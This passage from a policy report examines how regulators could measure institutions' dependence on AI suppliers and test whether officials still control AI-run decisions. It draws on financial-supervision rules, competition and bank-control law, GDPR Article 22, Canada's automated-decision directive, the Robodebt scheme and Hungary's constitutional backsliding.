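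No company that only develops AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the list. Google develops frontier models, and its cloud business is on the list. Many banks also use AI models through cloud companies on the list, but the supervisors designated those companies for their importance as ICT suppliers to finance, not as distributors of AI. CNA reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, considers AI companies likely to meet the criteria in future. It also reports that Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expects a designation "sooner rather than later".

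DORA also gives regulators limited powers. The supervisors can demand information, carry out inspections and penalise a provider that refuses to cooperate, but they can only recommend changes to how it manages its risks. If the provider ignores their recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it, which would be hardest where the firms depend on it most. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that DORA's third-party list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators may still have limited control over cloud providers.

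The United Kingdom gave its regulators stronger powers but has been slower to use them. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury may designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The regulators can then make rules for the company and give it directions. They published the detailed rules in November 2024. In July 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) still described the designation of major AI and cloud providers as anticipated by commentators.

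The delay came even though banks were already using AI. Shelby cites a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which about three quarters of firms used AI and foundation models accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses. The difference lies partly in how the law works. A US bank holding company that scores 130 points automatically becomes a systemically important bank, while a British minister can leave a supplier undesignated indefinitely.

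DORA and the UK regime also both aim to keep financial services running, which is a narrower purpose than preventing entrenchment. A supplier that never broke down but dictated terms to every bank in the country would meet the tests for designation, because those tests concern importance and substitutability. Regulators would then examine its backups and security, and it could pass every inspection without giving up any of its power.

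### Counting users over time

The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, comes closer to the idea of entrenched power. It places special duties on large technology companies it calls "gatekeepers". Under Article 3, a gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market and provide an important gateway for businesses to reach consumers. It must also have an "entrenched and durable position", or be likely to have one in the near future.

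The Act turns each condition into numbers:

- A company has a significant impact if its yearly turnover in the EU was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or its market value averaged at least €75 billion in the last one, and it provides the same service in at least three member states.
- Its service is an important gateway if it had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year.
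- Its position is entrenched and durable if the service reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

These thresholds create presumptions that a company can try to rebut. The European Commission can also designate a company that falls below them, after investigating factors such as customers' switching costs and the advantages of holding large amounts of data. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers, although neither met the thresholds. User numbers work better for social networks than for cloud computing, where a few thousand business customers may run services for tens of millions of people.

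The three-year rule gives the Commission evidence that a company's popularity is lasting, but weaker evidence that its users cannot leave. Forty-five million people may use a service for three years because they like it, even if they could easily replace it. A ministry may become unable to work without a model within eighteen months. An AI service that first reached the user numbers in 2025 could not meet the presumption until its 2027 figures were complete. The Commission could act sooner by showing that an entrenched position was foreseeable, but it would have to make its case without the presumption.

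The Digital Markets Act also covers only a fixed list of services, which includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing but not AI models. A company that sold a model directly to every ministry in Europe could therefore fall outside the Act unless the Commission could fit the model into an existing category.

The Digital Services Act uses the same figure of 45 million monthly users without the three-year wait, according to Hacker and colleagues. It can therefore apply to a new platform sooner, but it does not test whether the platform's position will last.

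The AI Act covers AI models, and the Commission uses the criteria in its Annex XIII to designate those with systemic risk. Most of the criteria concern properties of the model, such as its number of parameters, training data, training computation and test results, but two concern its reach. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. It must also consider the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

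A model with 10,000 business users must still meet the Act's requirement of capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. Reach therefore helps the Commission classify a powerful model but does little for classifying an ordinary one, even if thousands of public bodies cannot replace it.

Even without that restriction, the number of registered users would be a poor measure of dependence. A benefits agency that cannot pay anyone without a model counts as one user, the same as a company that uses the model to polish its emails. A software company that builds the model into a product for 3,000 hospitals may also count as one user, because the hospitals registered with the software company and not with the developer.

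### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results, which gives large companies much more weight than small ones. The index ranges from close to zero, when thousands of tiny companies compete, to 10,000, when one company has the whole market. The US Merger Guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

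Suppose three vendors supply a state's agencies with AI tools for drafting rulings, and their shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent. The index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. That is high, but an agency that lost one vendor could still turn to two others. Now suppose all three vendors resell the same developer's model. In the upstream market, where vendors buy models, the developer has 100 percent and the index is 10,000. If the developer raised its price or withdrew the model, it would affect all three vendors at once, and switching between them would not help. If the largest vendor instead built its own model and only the other two relied on the developer, the upstream index would be 5,000.

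The arithmetic is easy, but the upstream shares are hard to find. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a model usually passes from its developer through one or more companies that adapt it before it reaches a user such as a bank. Developers do not know how everyone will use their models, users do not know what happened earlier in the chain, and companies often keep what they know confidential. DORA addresses part of this by requiring financial firms to list important subcontractors in a register, but a firm can only record what its suppliers disclose. Outside finance, most agencies and companies have no such register.

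Published figures suggest that concentration varies widely across the supply chain. Citing other sources, Stead and Hobbs give Nvidia's share of AI chip sales, mentioned earlier, and report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. For cloud computing, the market research company Synergy Research Group estimated worldwide shares for the third quarter of 2025, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published British shares in July 2025. In December 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated how companies divided their spending on language models. Its ranking needs some caution because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which came first.

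| Market | Largest shares | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by value, first quarter of 2026 | Nvidia 83% | 6,900 to 7,200 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced semiconductors | TSMC about 90% | 8,100 to 8,200 |
| Cloud infrastructure worldwide, third quarter of 2025 | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | About 1,500 |
| Cloud infrastructure in the UK, 2025 decision | Amazon and Microsoft 30 to 40% each | At least 1,800 |
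| Companies' spending on language models, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,800 to 2,900 |

The index values are calculated from the shares. Nvidia's 83 percent alone contributes 6,889 points, and the total would reach its maximum of 7,178 if a single rival had the other 17 percent. The worldwide cloud figure assumes that every other provider is far smaller than Google. Stead and Hobbs also report that the three largest owners together hold two-thirds of AI computing capacity, but this combined share is not enough to calculate a usable index. The three would contribute about 1,500 points if their shares were equal, but more than 4,400 if one of them held nearly all of the two-thirds.

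The two cloud figures differ because they describe different markets. A hospital in Leeds may need a provider with British data centres and local support, so the worldwide figure understates how hard it would be for the hospital to change providers. The British figure may understate this too, if one provider already holds the hospital's records and moving them would take a year.

A high concentration index does not always mean that a supplier can cut customers off quickly. Nvidia and TSMC dominate their markets more than any model developer does, but a company that has bought a chip can keep using it if its relations with Nvidia deteriorate. Concentration in chips limits who can build or expand AI systems over several years. Most customers of the leading model developers do not possess the model. They send requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company, so the service can stop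 the same day, with immediate effects on an agency that relies on it.

### Three disputes over access in 2026

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, a "warning shot" for the risks of concentrated power. The department wanted to be free to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the department six months to phase them out. The department also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court.

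Before the dispute, the concentration index would have depended on whether an official measured the department's contracts or its classified systems. In 2025 the department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Measured by those ceilings, each company had 25 percent and the index was 2,500, the lowest possible for four suppliers. But press reports during the dispute described Claude as the only model of its kind on the department's classified networks, which would put the index for that work at 10,000. An official who looked only at the contracts would have seen healthy competition and missed the department's complete reliance on one company for classified work.

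The dispute also showed that a government and its AI supplier can depend on each other. Anthropic could refuse terms because the department had no immediate replacement on those networks, and the government could threaten Anthropic's business with other customers. None of the indicators measures a state's power over its supplier, though this is an important reason a supplier may fail to entrench its own power.

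The suspension of Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, illustrates a narrower problem, in which a customer loses a model while its supplier stays in business. Providers' market shares would not have shown which customers were exposed. A company that could move its work to another model faced little risk, while one that had tuned its instructions and tests to Fable 5 might have needed weeks to adapt. A register would have revealed this difference only if customers had recorded which model each service used and whether they had tried an alternative.

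OpenAI's plan to end access for Cursor, an AI coding tool, had a different cause. OpenAI announced it in August 2026, after Cursor was bought by SpaceX, which develops competing AI models. Cursor offered its users models from several developers, so an index of its suppliers would have suggested moderate dependence, and losing one would not have closed the product. The indicators could not have warned Cursor's users about the timing, because the change was in Cursor's ownership, not in any company's market share.

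| Indicator | Anthropic and the Department of War | Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI and Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-style score | Anthropic's general importance, but not its role on classified networks | Anthropic's importance, but not that of one model | OpenAI's general importance |
| DORA-style contract register | Reliance on Claude for classified work | Which services used the model, if customers recorded it | Cursor's contract with OpenAI and its other suppliers |
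| Digital Markets Act presumption | Nothing, since models are not a listed service | Nothing | Nothing |
| Annex XIII reach criteria | Number of EU users only | Number of EU users only | Cursor as perhaps one business user, whatever the number of its own users |
| Concentration index | 2,500 by contract ceiling, 10,000 on classified networks | Anthropic's share of the market | Moderate dependence among Cursor's suppliers |

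These indicators could still be useful even though they did not predict the disputes. The bank score measures how much harm a bank's failure would do without predicting failures, and an indicator of dependence could reasonably do the same for a loss of access. By that standard, the register does best, because it records what the customer uses a supplier for and whether the customer has an alternative. Market shares and user numbers are easier to collect, but they describe only the supplier's position.

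### How long would it take to leave?

Customers can estimate their dependence on a supplier by working out how long they would need to replace it. The six months that the government allowed the Department of War is a rough estimate of this kind, although it may have reflected politics as much as engineering. Shelby proposes a more careful method for financial firms, in which the firm lists every AI component behind an important service and puts each in one of three classes. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable time and effort, degradable if the firm could fall back on a manual process or simpler software, and irreducible if there is no workable fallback.

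Shelby gives the example of a bank that replaces its rule-based transaction-monitoring software with a machine-learning model. If the bank keeps the old software in working order, the model is degradable. If the bank has retired the old software and has no other fallback, the model is irreducible, even if it is accurate, fair and well documented. Shelby also recommends adding up a provider's role across services, because a company that supports five minor functions may matter more than one that supports a single major one.

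The classification depends on honest answers about fallbacks. Many organizations would describe their staff as the fallback, but Shelby argues that people are a safeguard only if the organization still employs enough of them, they can still do the work without AI, and they practise it. The state benefits agency whose caseworkers have retired might still have a manual for processing claims by hand, so its model would appear degradable. If the agency switched the model off for a week and its remaining staff completed 2 percent of the usual rulings, the model would be irreducible. The test would cost money and delay some payments, so it would be better to run it on a small share of claims.

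Time to exit could also provide a threshold, which the other indicators lack. British financial firms must already set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the longest or most extensive disruption they could accept. A regulator could compare a tolerance like this with the time to exit. If claimants can manage for two weeks without a payment and the agency would need six months to work without its supplier, the agency is too dependent, whatever the supplier's market share. The limit would come from the needs of the people who use the service, so the regulator would not have to choose one number for the whole economy.

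Shelby presents the method as a qualitative tool and has illustrated it only with invented cases, so nobody knows whether two assessors would classify the same system the same way. Managers who chose a supplier have a reason to underestimate how long leaving it would take. If every agency names the same fallback provider, that provider might be unable to serve them all at once, and only a regulator with everyone's answers could spot the problem.

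A short exit time also does not guarantee that people are still in charge. An agency that could switch from one company's model to another's overnight would not depend on a single provider, even if its staff no longer made any decisions themselves.

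## Can the law test who really controls an institution that runs on AI?

A control-based trigger takes effect when one party gains the practical ability to direct another's decisions, even if the first party has never used that ability or harmed anyone. Competition and banking regulators have used such triggers for decades, mainly because an investor can run a company without owning most of its shares. A similar trigger could cover an agency whose staff no longer make its decisions, whichever AI supplier the agency uses.

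### Control over companies

The EU's Merger Regulation, *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (Council of the European Union, 2004), requires large companies to notify the European Commission before one takes control of another. Article 3 defines control as the "possibility of exercising decisive influence" on a business through rights, contracts or any other means. In its guidance, the European Commission (2008) explains that officials do not have to show that anyone has used this influence or ever will. The possibility must be effective, however, so a right that exists only on paper is not enough.

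A finding of control only starts a review, in which the Commission considers whether the deal would significantly impede competition. It does not imply wrongdoing, and the Commission approves most deals. AI legislators could also separate the test that triggers a review from the judgement about harm. A low threshold for reviewing an institution would then be easier to defend, because a finding of control would carry no penalty.

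The guidance also recognizes that a company can acquire control without intending to, for instance when another large shareholder sells its shares. A test of control that doesn't require intent would be useful for AI, since outsiders can rarely tell whether an institution came to depend on a supplier by accident or because the supplier planned it.

An ordinary AI supplier would still rarely meet the EU test. Under the guidance, economic dependence can amount to control, but only in exceptional circumstances, such as when very important long-term supply agreements are combined with structural links between the companies. A contract can confer control by itself only if it gives one company control of the other's management and resources, lasts a very long time and ordinarily cannot be ended early. In the Le Méridien hotels case, which the Commission cites, the management agreements ran for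 10 to 15 years. In a 1992 case, the Commission found no control because the commercial agreements were temporary. An AI subscription that a customer could cancel every year would look temporary too, even if the customer could not work without it.

The guidance on outsourcing is even less helpful. If a company outsources its IT work, the arrangement is normally just a service contract, even if the supplier can direct the customer's own staff, as long as those staff work only for that customer. The Merger Regulation would therefore not apply if the state benefits agency let an AI company run its claims department. The regulation protects competition between businesses, and an agency that pays benefits has no market turnover to acquire.

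The Merger Regulation also uses firmer rules to decide whether a deal is large enough to review. Officials add up the turnover of each company's group, and they mostly decide who belongs to a group by fixed tests, such as owning more than half the voting rights. According to the European Commission (2021), these rules are firmer because officials need criteria they can readily verify. An AI law could similarly use numbers to decide which institutions to examine and a more flexible test to decide who controls them.

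US banking law shows why fixed numbers are not enough on their own. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which regulates companies that control banks, a company at first had control only if it held at least 25 percent of a class of voting shares or controlled the election of most directors. According to the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), Congress added a third test in 1970 because it was concerned that investors could stay just under both limits and still direct a bank. This test allows the Federal Reserve to find that a company has control if it exercises a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies.

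The Federal Reserve interprets this test broadly. An investor can have a controlling influence even if it does not always get its way, and a federal appeals court has described the standard as "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". Because investors could not easily tell whether they met the test, the Federal Reserve published a set of presumptions in 2020, some of which consider both an investor's shareholding and its other business with the company. The law firm Covington's summary, *The Federal Reserve's Final Control Rule* (2020), gives the limits for business ties.

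| Investor's share of the votes | Business ties that create a presumption of control |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | None; the statute presumes that the investor has no control |
| 5% to under 10% | 10% or more of the company's revenues or expenses |
| 10% to under 15% | 5% or more |
| 15% to under 25% | 2% or more |
| 25% or more | None needed; the investor has control by statute |

If an investor owns 12 percent of a bank and also sells it software, the business ties create a presumption of control when the software accounts for 5 percent of the bank's expenses, but not when it accounts for 4 percent. Neither the shares nor the software contract would be enough alone. A test for AI could combine moderate signs in the same way, such as a large share of an agency's decisions drafted by one model and few staff who could draft them without it.

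The presumption closest to an AI supplier's position is based on a contract rather than shares. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021), the Federal Reserve presumes that one company controls another if a management contract lets it direct or strongly influence how the other is run. An arrangement that let an AI company's system set a bank's lending policy might come close to such a contract, although an ordinary software licence would not.

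A company that receives a preliminary finding of control has 30 days to submit a plan for ending the relationship, apply for permission to keep it, or contest the finding. If the Federal Reserve confirms the finding, it can order the company to end the relationship or seek approval (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), without waiting for the bank to lose money.

Some commenters on the draft rule objected that it confused influence over a business relationship with influence over a company. This is also the best argument against applying such tests to AI suppliers. Supplying all of a hospital's beds does not give a manufacturer control of the hospital. But the argument is much weaker when the customer is buying decisions, such as which patients to admit.

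California's SB 53 already uses corporate control to decide which companies have the most duties, because its $500 million revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates. In the text reproduced by AGORA, an affiliate is a person who directly or indirectly controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another. A developer that earned $50 million would therefore count as large if its parent company earned $2 billion. The legislature did not define "control" there, and the law's definition of harm mentions control only when a model evades its developer or user.

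### When a recommendation becomes the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, deals with control over individual decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company could try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends.

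The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it told her the number and the general method but kept the weighting of the factors secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract.

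The ruling depended on evidence of how banks behaved. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). The CJEU worried that a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22 and leave a gap in people's protection, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR*. Under that reading, the bank could hardly explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision. The CJEU also read the article as a general prohibition, so it protects people without their having to object.

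The same reasoning could apply to the state benefits agency. Its caseworkers sign every ruling, but if they almost always accept the model's draft, the draft is in practice the decision. A regulator could show this from the agency's records without finding that any ruling was wrong.

A high rate of agreement can also mean that the model is usually right. To check whether caseworkers are really reviewing its drafts, an auditor could slip 200 deliberately wrong ones into a batch of 20,000, without letting any of them reach a claimant. Catching 180 would show that caseworkers review the drafts they approve, while catching only 10 would show that they sign without deciding. The check would take some staff time, and the auditor would have to repeat it without warning, because caseworkers who expected it might read more carefully than usual.

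Article 22 is a limited safeguard against entrenchment. It allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. A government could therefore automate its benefits system by passing a statute. The German government had relied on a national law to permit credit scoring, and the court left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether that law was valid. The article also covers only decisions about individuals. It does not apply when a ministry can no longer write its own regulations without a model, because no single person has received an automated decision.

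The duration of harm is a factor in Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. The directive covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement. Before using such a system, a department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. Each level describes the likely effect on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the environment.

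| Level | Likely effect | How long it lasts | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Moderate | Probably reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person |

SB 53 has no equivalent of the third column. Under the Canadian directive, a system can reach the highest level because its effects are irreversible, even if it never causes a disaster. The department also assesses the system before putting it into use.

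The levels are less strict than they look because a department can avoid the requirement that a person make the final decision by adopting other safeguards. Departments answer questions about a system's risks and about their safeguards, and enough safeguards reduce the risk score by 15 percent. A system with 55 percent of the possible risk points would normally be at level III, which begins just above 50 percent. With enough safeguards, it drops to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision.

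The directive also assesses one system at a time. A department might automate 40 minor tasks, each correctly assessed at level I, and find after ten years that its staff could not do any of them. To find this dependence, someone would have to look at the department as a whole, as in the approach of Hacker and colleagues, who treat AI embedded in institutions as a separate level of systemic risk.

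### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government sent hundreds of thousands of people unlawful demands for money through an automated scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme, which most people would not call AI, calculated debts from the difference between tax records and the incomes people had reported while receiving benefits.

The calculation wrongly assumed that people earned their income evenly over time. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only what employers had paid over a longer period. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lived on benefits for six months without earning anything. The system would average the income over 26 fortnights and assign the student A$1,000 in each one, including the 13 on benefits. It would then treat the income in those 13 fortnights as undeclared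 and calculate a debt, although the student had reported everything correctly.

Government staff had previously treated such differences as a reason to investigate and asked employers for records. Under Robodebt, people who received a letter had to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips several years old. The number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

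According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment in a class action, the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each, and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving demands.

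California's definition of catastrophic risk would not have covered the scheme even if a frontier model had run it. The money collected was worth a little over US$500 million, officials had approved the method, and the demands went out separately over four years, with no one day that stands out as the date of the incident.

Several warnings failed to stop Robodebt. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, decided that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and made similar decisions afterwards. The government accepted those decisions without appealing but kept using the method for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government,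 examined the scheme in 2017 but did not challenge its legality. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office.

Lawsuits finally stopped it. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, helped two women bring test cases in the Federal Court. The government cancelled the first woman's debt, which left little for the court to decide. Deanna Amato brought the second case over a debt of under A$3,000. While her case was under way, the government's most senior legal adviser concluded that the method was unlawful. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer rely on averaging alone, and about a week later it conceded Amato's case.

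In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million. It agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in the class action and, in September 2025, a further A$475 million.

Robodebt is strong evidence that an automated system can cause serious harm for years without a discrete incident. It is weaker evidence about the loss of human control, because officials understood the formula and could have changed it or switched it off at any time. The people who received the letters lacked control, and the tribunal could cancel their debts only one at a time.

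### How much governments and companies now delegate

Since 2025, governments have begun to use language models for work closer to policymaking. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to help write and amend its laws. Officials expected this to make lawmaking 70 percent faster. In July the *Washington Post* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, had built an AI tool to help eliminate about half of the roughly 200,000 federal rules. The housing department had used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks.

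ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. According to a presentation to staff, the model could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. The department's general counsel told colleagues he wanted rules that were "good enough".

AI is also used in decisions about individuals. In January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI tools to check whether certain treatments are necessary. The companies receive a share of what Medicare saves when it does not pay for a treatment. A qualified clinician must approve each refusal, but the clinician works for a company that earns more if Medicare pays less. The presence of a human reviewer is therefore not enough to show who controls the outcome.

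None of these examples proves that officials have lost control. Several are plans or claims about speed, and US agencies must still consult the public on most new rules and defend them in court. The reports also leave out information needed to test control, such as how often officials reject the model's text and whether they could still write the rule without the model.

Anthropic has published a more direct measure of delegation in its own research. In September 2026 it reported that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. In this index, Claude can lead work that people still supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result depends partly on how Claude judges itself. Anthropic also has reasons to want a high figure, which makes its models look capable, though it may also invite regulation.

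Even if the exact numbers are wrong, a change of this size in six months could go unnoticed for months under yearly reviews. A regulator that assessed the company in February would have recorded almost no delegation and might not have looked again until the following February. No government appears to publish a similar figure for its own agencies, although the agencies have the records needed to produce one.

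The index also cannot show who is in control. Anthropic's researchers may control Claude's work well at an index of 26 percent if they read it closely and often change its direction, but they might control it poorly at 5 percent if nobody checked the results. A measure of delegation is therefore more useful for choosing where to inspect than for predicting what an inspection will find.

### A four-part test as an illustration

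A legislature could combine these ideas into a rule for public bodies that use AI to decide cases or draft regulations. The body would come under review unless its own officials could change the system's instructions, inspect its records, overrule it, and replace it within a set time. This rule is an illustration and does not come from any of the writers or laws discussed here. Stead and Hobbs warn that someone with privileged access to AI embedded in government could overwhelm checks and balances, but they do not propose a test of control.

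| What officials must be able to do | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Ask them to apply a new eligibility rule without the supplier's help |
| Inspect the records | Choose 50 past rulings and ask them to trace what the system received and produced |
| Overrule the system | Add wrong drafts and count how many they stop |
| Replace it in time | Run a small share of cases without it and estimate how long a full change would take |

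Each check concerns practical ability, just as the Merger Regulation requires a possibility of influence to be effective. A director's legal right to overrule a model would not be enough if nobody on the staff could tell which rulings were wrong. The time limit could be based on the longest interruption the service's users could bear.

The benefits agency would probably pass the first two checks and fail the others. Its managers can rewrite the model's instructions, and it keeps every draft. But its remaining staff approve drafts they cannot assess, and they could not process claims without the model. The agency would come under review even if all its rulings had been correct and no one had ever complained.

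An agency may write its own instructions while the supplier updates the underlying model, and an update can change how the system applies the same instructions. A rule based on the first check would therefore have to cover the supplier's changes too, for example by letting the agency test each new version and refuse it. Records show what went into a model and what came out, but not necessarily why the model produced that output, so officials could trace a ruling and still be unable to explain it.

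The fourth check alone would catch too much. For example, it could catch an old tax office database that would take five years to replace, even though the database only stores records and does not decide what anyone owes. The rule could avoid this by covering only systems that recommend or make decisions, and by treating slow replacement as more serious when officials also failed to overrule the system. The Federal Reserve combines factors in a similar way when it lowers the limit on business ties as an investor's shareholding grows.

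Agencies would also have reasons to avoid the review. A manager who had saved money by cutting staff would not want to show that the remaining staff could not do the work, and might train a small team only to pass the inspection. An independent auditor would reduce this problem but need people who understood both the agency's work and the technology. For small agencies, the checks could cost more than the AI saved.

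Robodebt shows a more serious weakness in the test, because the government would have passed every check. Its officials could change the formula, read the records, cancel any debt and return to manual investigations. A president's office that used AI systems to carry out its orders without objection would pass too. The test can detect when an institution has lost control to a machine or a supplier, but not when its leaders use machines to escape everyone else's control.

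To cover that danger, the rule would have to depend on whether someone outside the institution could inspect the system and overrule both its individual decisions and the method behind them. Carney could cancel the debts that came before him, but he could not stop the government from calculating thousands more in the same way. The government kept using the method for more than two and a half years after his first decision against it.

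## How has constitutional law dealt with checks and balances that erode step by step?

Robodebt lasted for years because nobody outside the Australian government could stop it from using an unlawful method. Democratic backsliding is a broader version of this problem, in which elected leaders weaken the courts, legislatures and news organizations that could stop them. It usually happens through a series of small, mostly legal changes, so it has given the law more experience with gradual entrenchment than any other field has.

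### From coups to gradual erosion

A coup happens on a particular date and plainly breaks the law. Bermeo (2016) argues in *On Democratic Backsliding* that coups without any promise of new elections have become rarer since the Cold War, as has blatant fraud on election day, while executive aggrandizement has become more common. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, each time making it a little harder for the opposition to challenge the government. Leaders also tilt elections long before polling day, for instance by limiting their opponents' access to the media.

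These methods are hard to resist because a leader who packs a court can point to an election victory and a vote in parliament. But *On Democratic Backsliding* also argues that today's backsliding is easier to reverse than the coups of the past, because the institutions survive in a weakened form and a later government can repair them.

The law professors Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg make a similar distinction between "authoritarian reversion", a rapid and nearly complete collapse of democracy, and "constitutional retrogression", a slow erosion. They define retrogression as a simultaneous decline in competitive elections, the rights to political speech and association, and the rule of law in the courts and the administration. By this definition, a government that only harasses newspapers has done something wrong but has not caused a retrogression. Requiring all three to decline at once makes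 the concept more precise but delays the diagnosis until the damage is broad.

Huq and Ginsburg found that the risk of reversion had fallen around the world over a quarter of a century, while the risk of retrogression had risen sharply. They concluded that constitutions offer only weak protection against retrogression, so a democracy's survival depends more on its political leaders, popular resistance and party politics than on its institutions. According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Can democracy survive*, they identified significant backsliding in 25 countries since the Second World War.

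Huq and Ginsburg argued on the legal blog Balkinization (2017) that some slippage from democratic ideals may be inevitable, but that not every amount of it is harmless. They were replying to the objection that every democracy falls short of its ideals, so a little more slippage is no cause for alarm. Their answer is sound but does not settle how much is too much.

Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, studied 16 cases of backsliding, including the United States, to find out why oppositions fail to stop it. They blame political polarization, leaders' control of the legislature, and gradualness itself. Small abuses divide the opposition because some members want to protest at once while others think the latest change is not worth a fight.

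### Why Hungary's laws were hard to fault one by one

Hungary under Viktor Orbán is the case lawyers discuss most. His party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote in 2010 and 68 percent of the seats in parliament. That was more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution, and in 2011 Fidesz replaced it. Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist at Princeton who studies constitutions, calls the result a "Frankenstate", a government assembled from parts that look normal in other democracies but are dangerous in combination.

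Some of the changes to Hungary's constitutional court and elections illustrate her argument, because a defender could find a respectable precedent for each.

| Change in Hungary | Similar rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| The governing party could nominate constitutional judges alone and elect them with a two-thirds vote | German legislators also elect constitutional judges by two-thirds |
| The constitutional court grew from 11 judges to 15 | Italy's constitutional court has 15 judges |
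| The court lost most of its power to review tax and budget laws | Dutch courts cannot review any act of parliament against the constitution |
| The winners of single districts took 106 of the 199 seats in parliament | Britain fills every seat in the House of Commons this way |

Germany's two-thirds rule for electing constitutional judges makes parties compromise, because none has two-thirds of the seats. In Hungary, Fidesz had two-thirds, so the same rule let it choose every new judge. It could then add four seats to the court and fill them too. Someone comparing each Hungarian law with its foreign equivalent would have missed the danger, which came from the combination of laws and the size of Fidesz's majority.

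The EU challenged some of the laws individually. In 2011 Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which quickly forced out many of the country's most senior judges. The European Commission sued on grounds of age discrimination because EU law clearly prohibited it, so the case never tested whether the government was taking over the judiciary. The Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in November 2012. Hungary changed the law, but by then the government had filled many of the leading posts.

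In *Autocratic Legalism*, Scheppele argues that leaders like Orbán may not look like autocrats at first, but they often copy one another's tactics, so observers can learn the warning signs. Official checklists are less useful for this. A Verfassungsblog essay criticised the EU for judging the rule of law by lists of laws and institutions, a test passed most easily by a "Frankenstate", which combines individually reasonable laws into an undemocratic whole.

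AI rules that assess one system at a time, as Canada's directive does, also miss harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose a state lets a model draft its benefit rulings, shortens the deadline for appeals, and signs a contract that keeps the model's instructions secret. Each step has precedents, but together they leave claimants little time to challenge a ruling that nobody will explain. A reviewer who asked how easily claimants could still challenge a decision would notice the problem. This cumulative test is less predictable, though, because a step that would have been lawful last year might fail this year only because of what the government did in between.

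### Article 7 and the votes it needs

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows the EU to suspend some of a member state's rights, including its vote, for seriously violating basic values such as democracy and the rule of law. As a legal test, Article 7 is well suited to gradual erosion. The first stage requires only a "clear risk of a serious breach", so the EU can act before the harm is complete, and it can consider a country's whole record.

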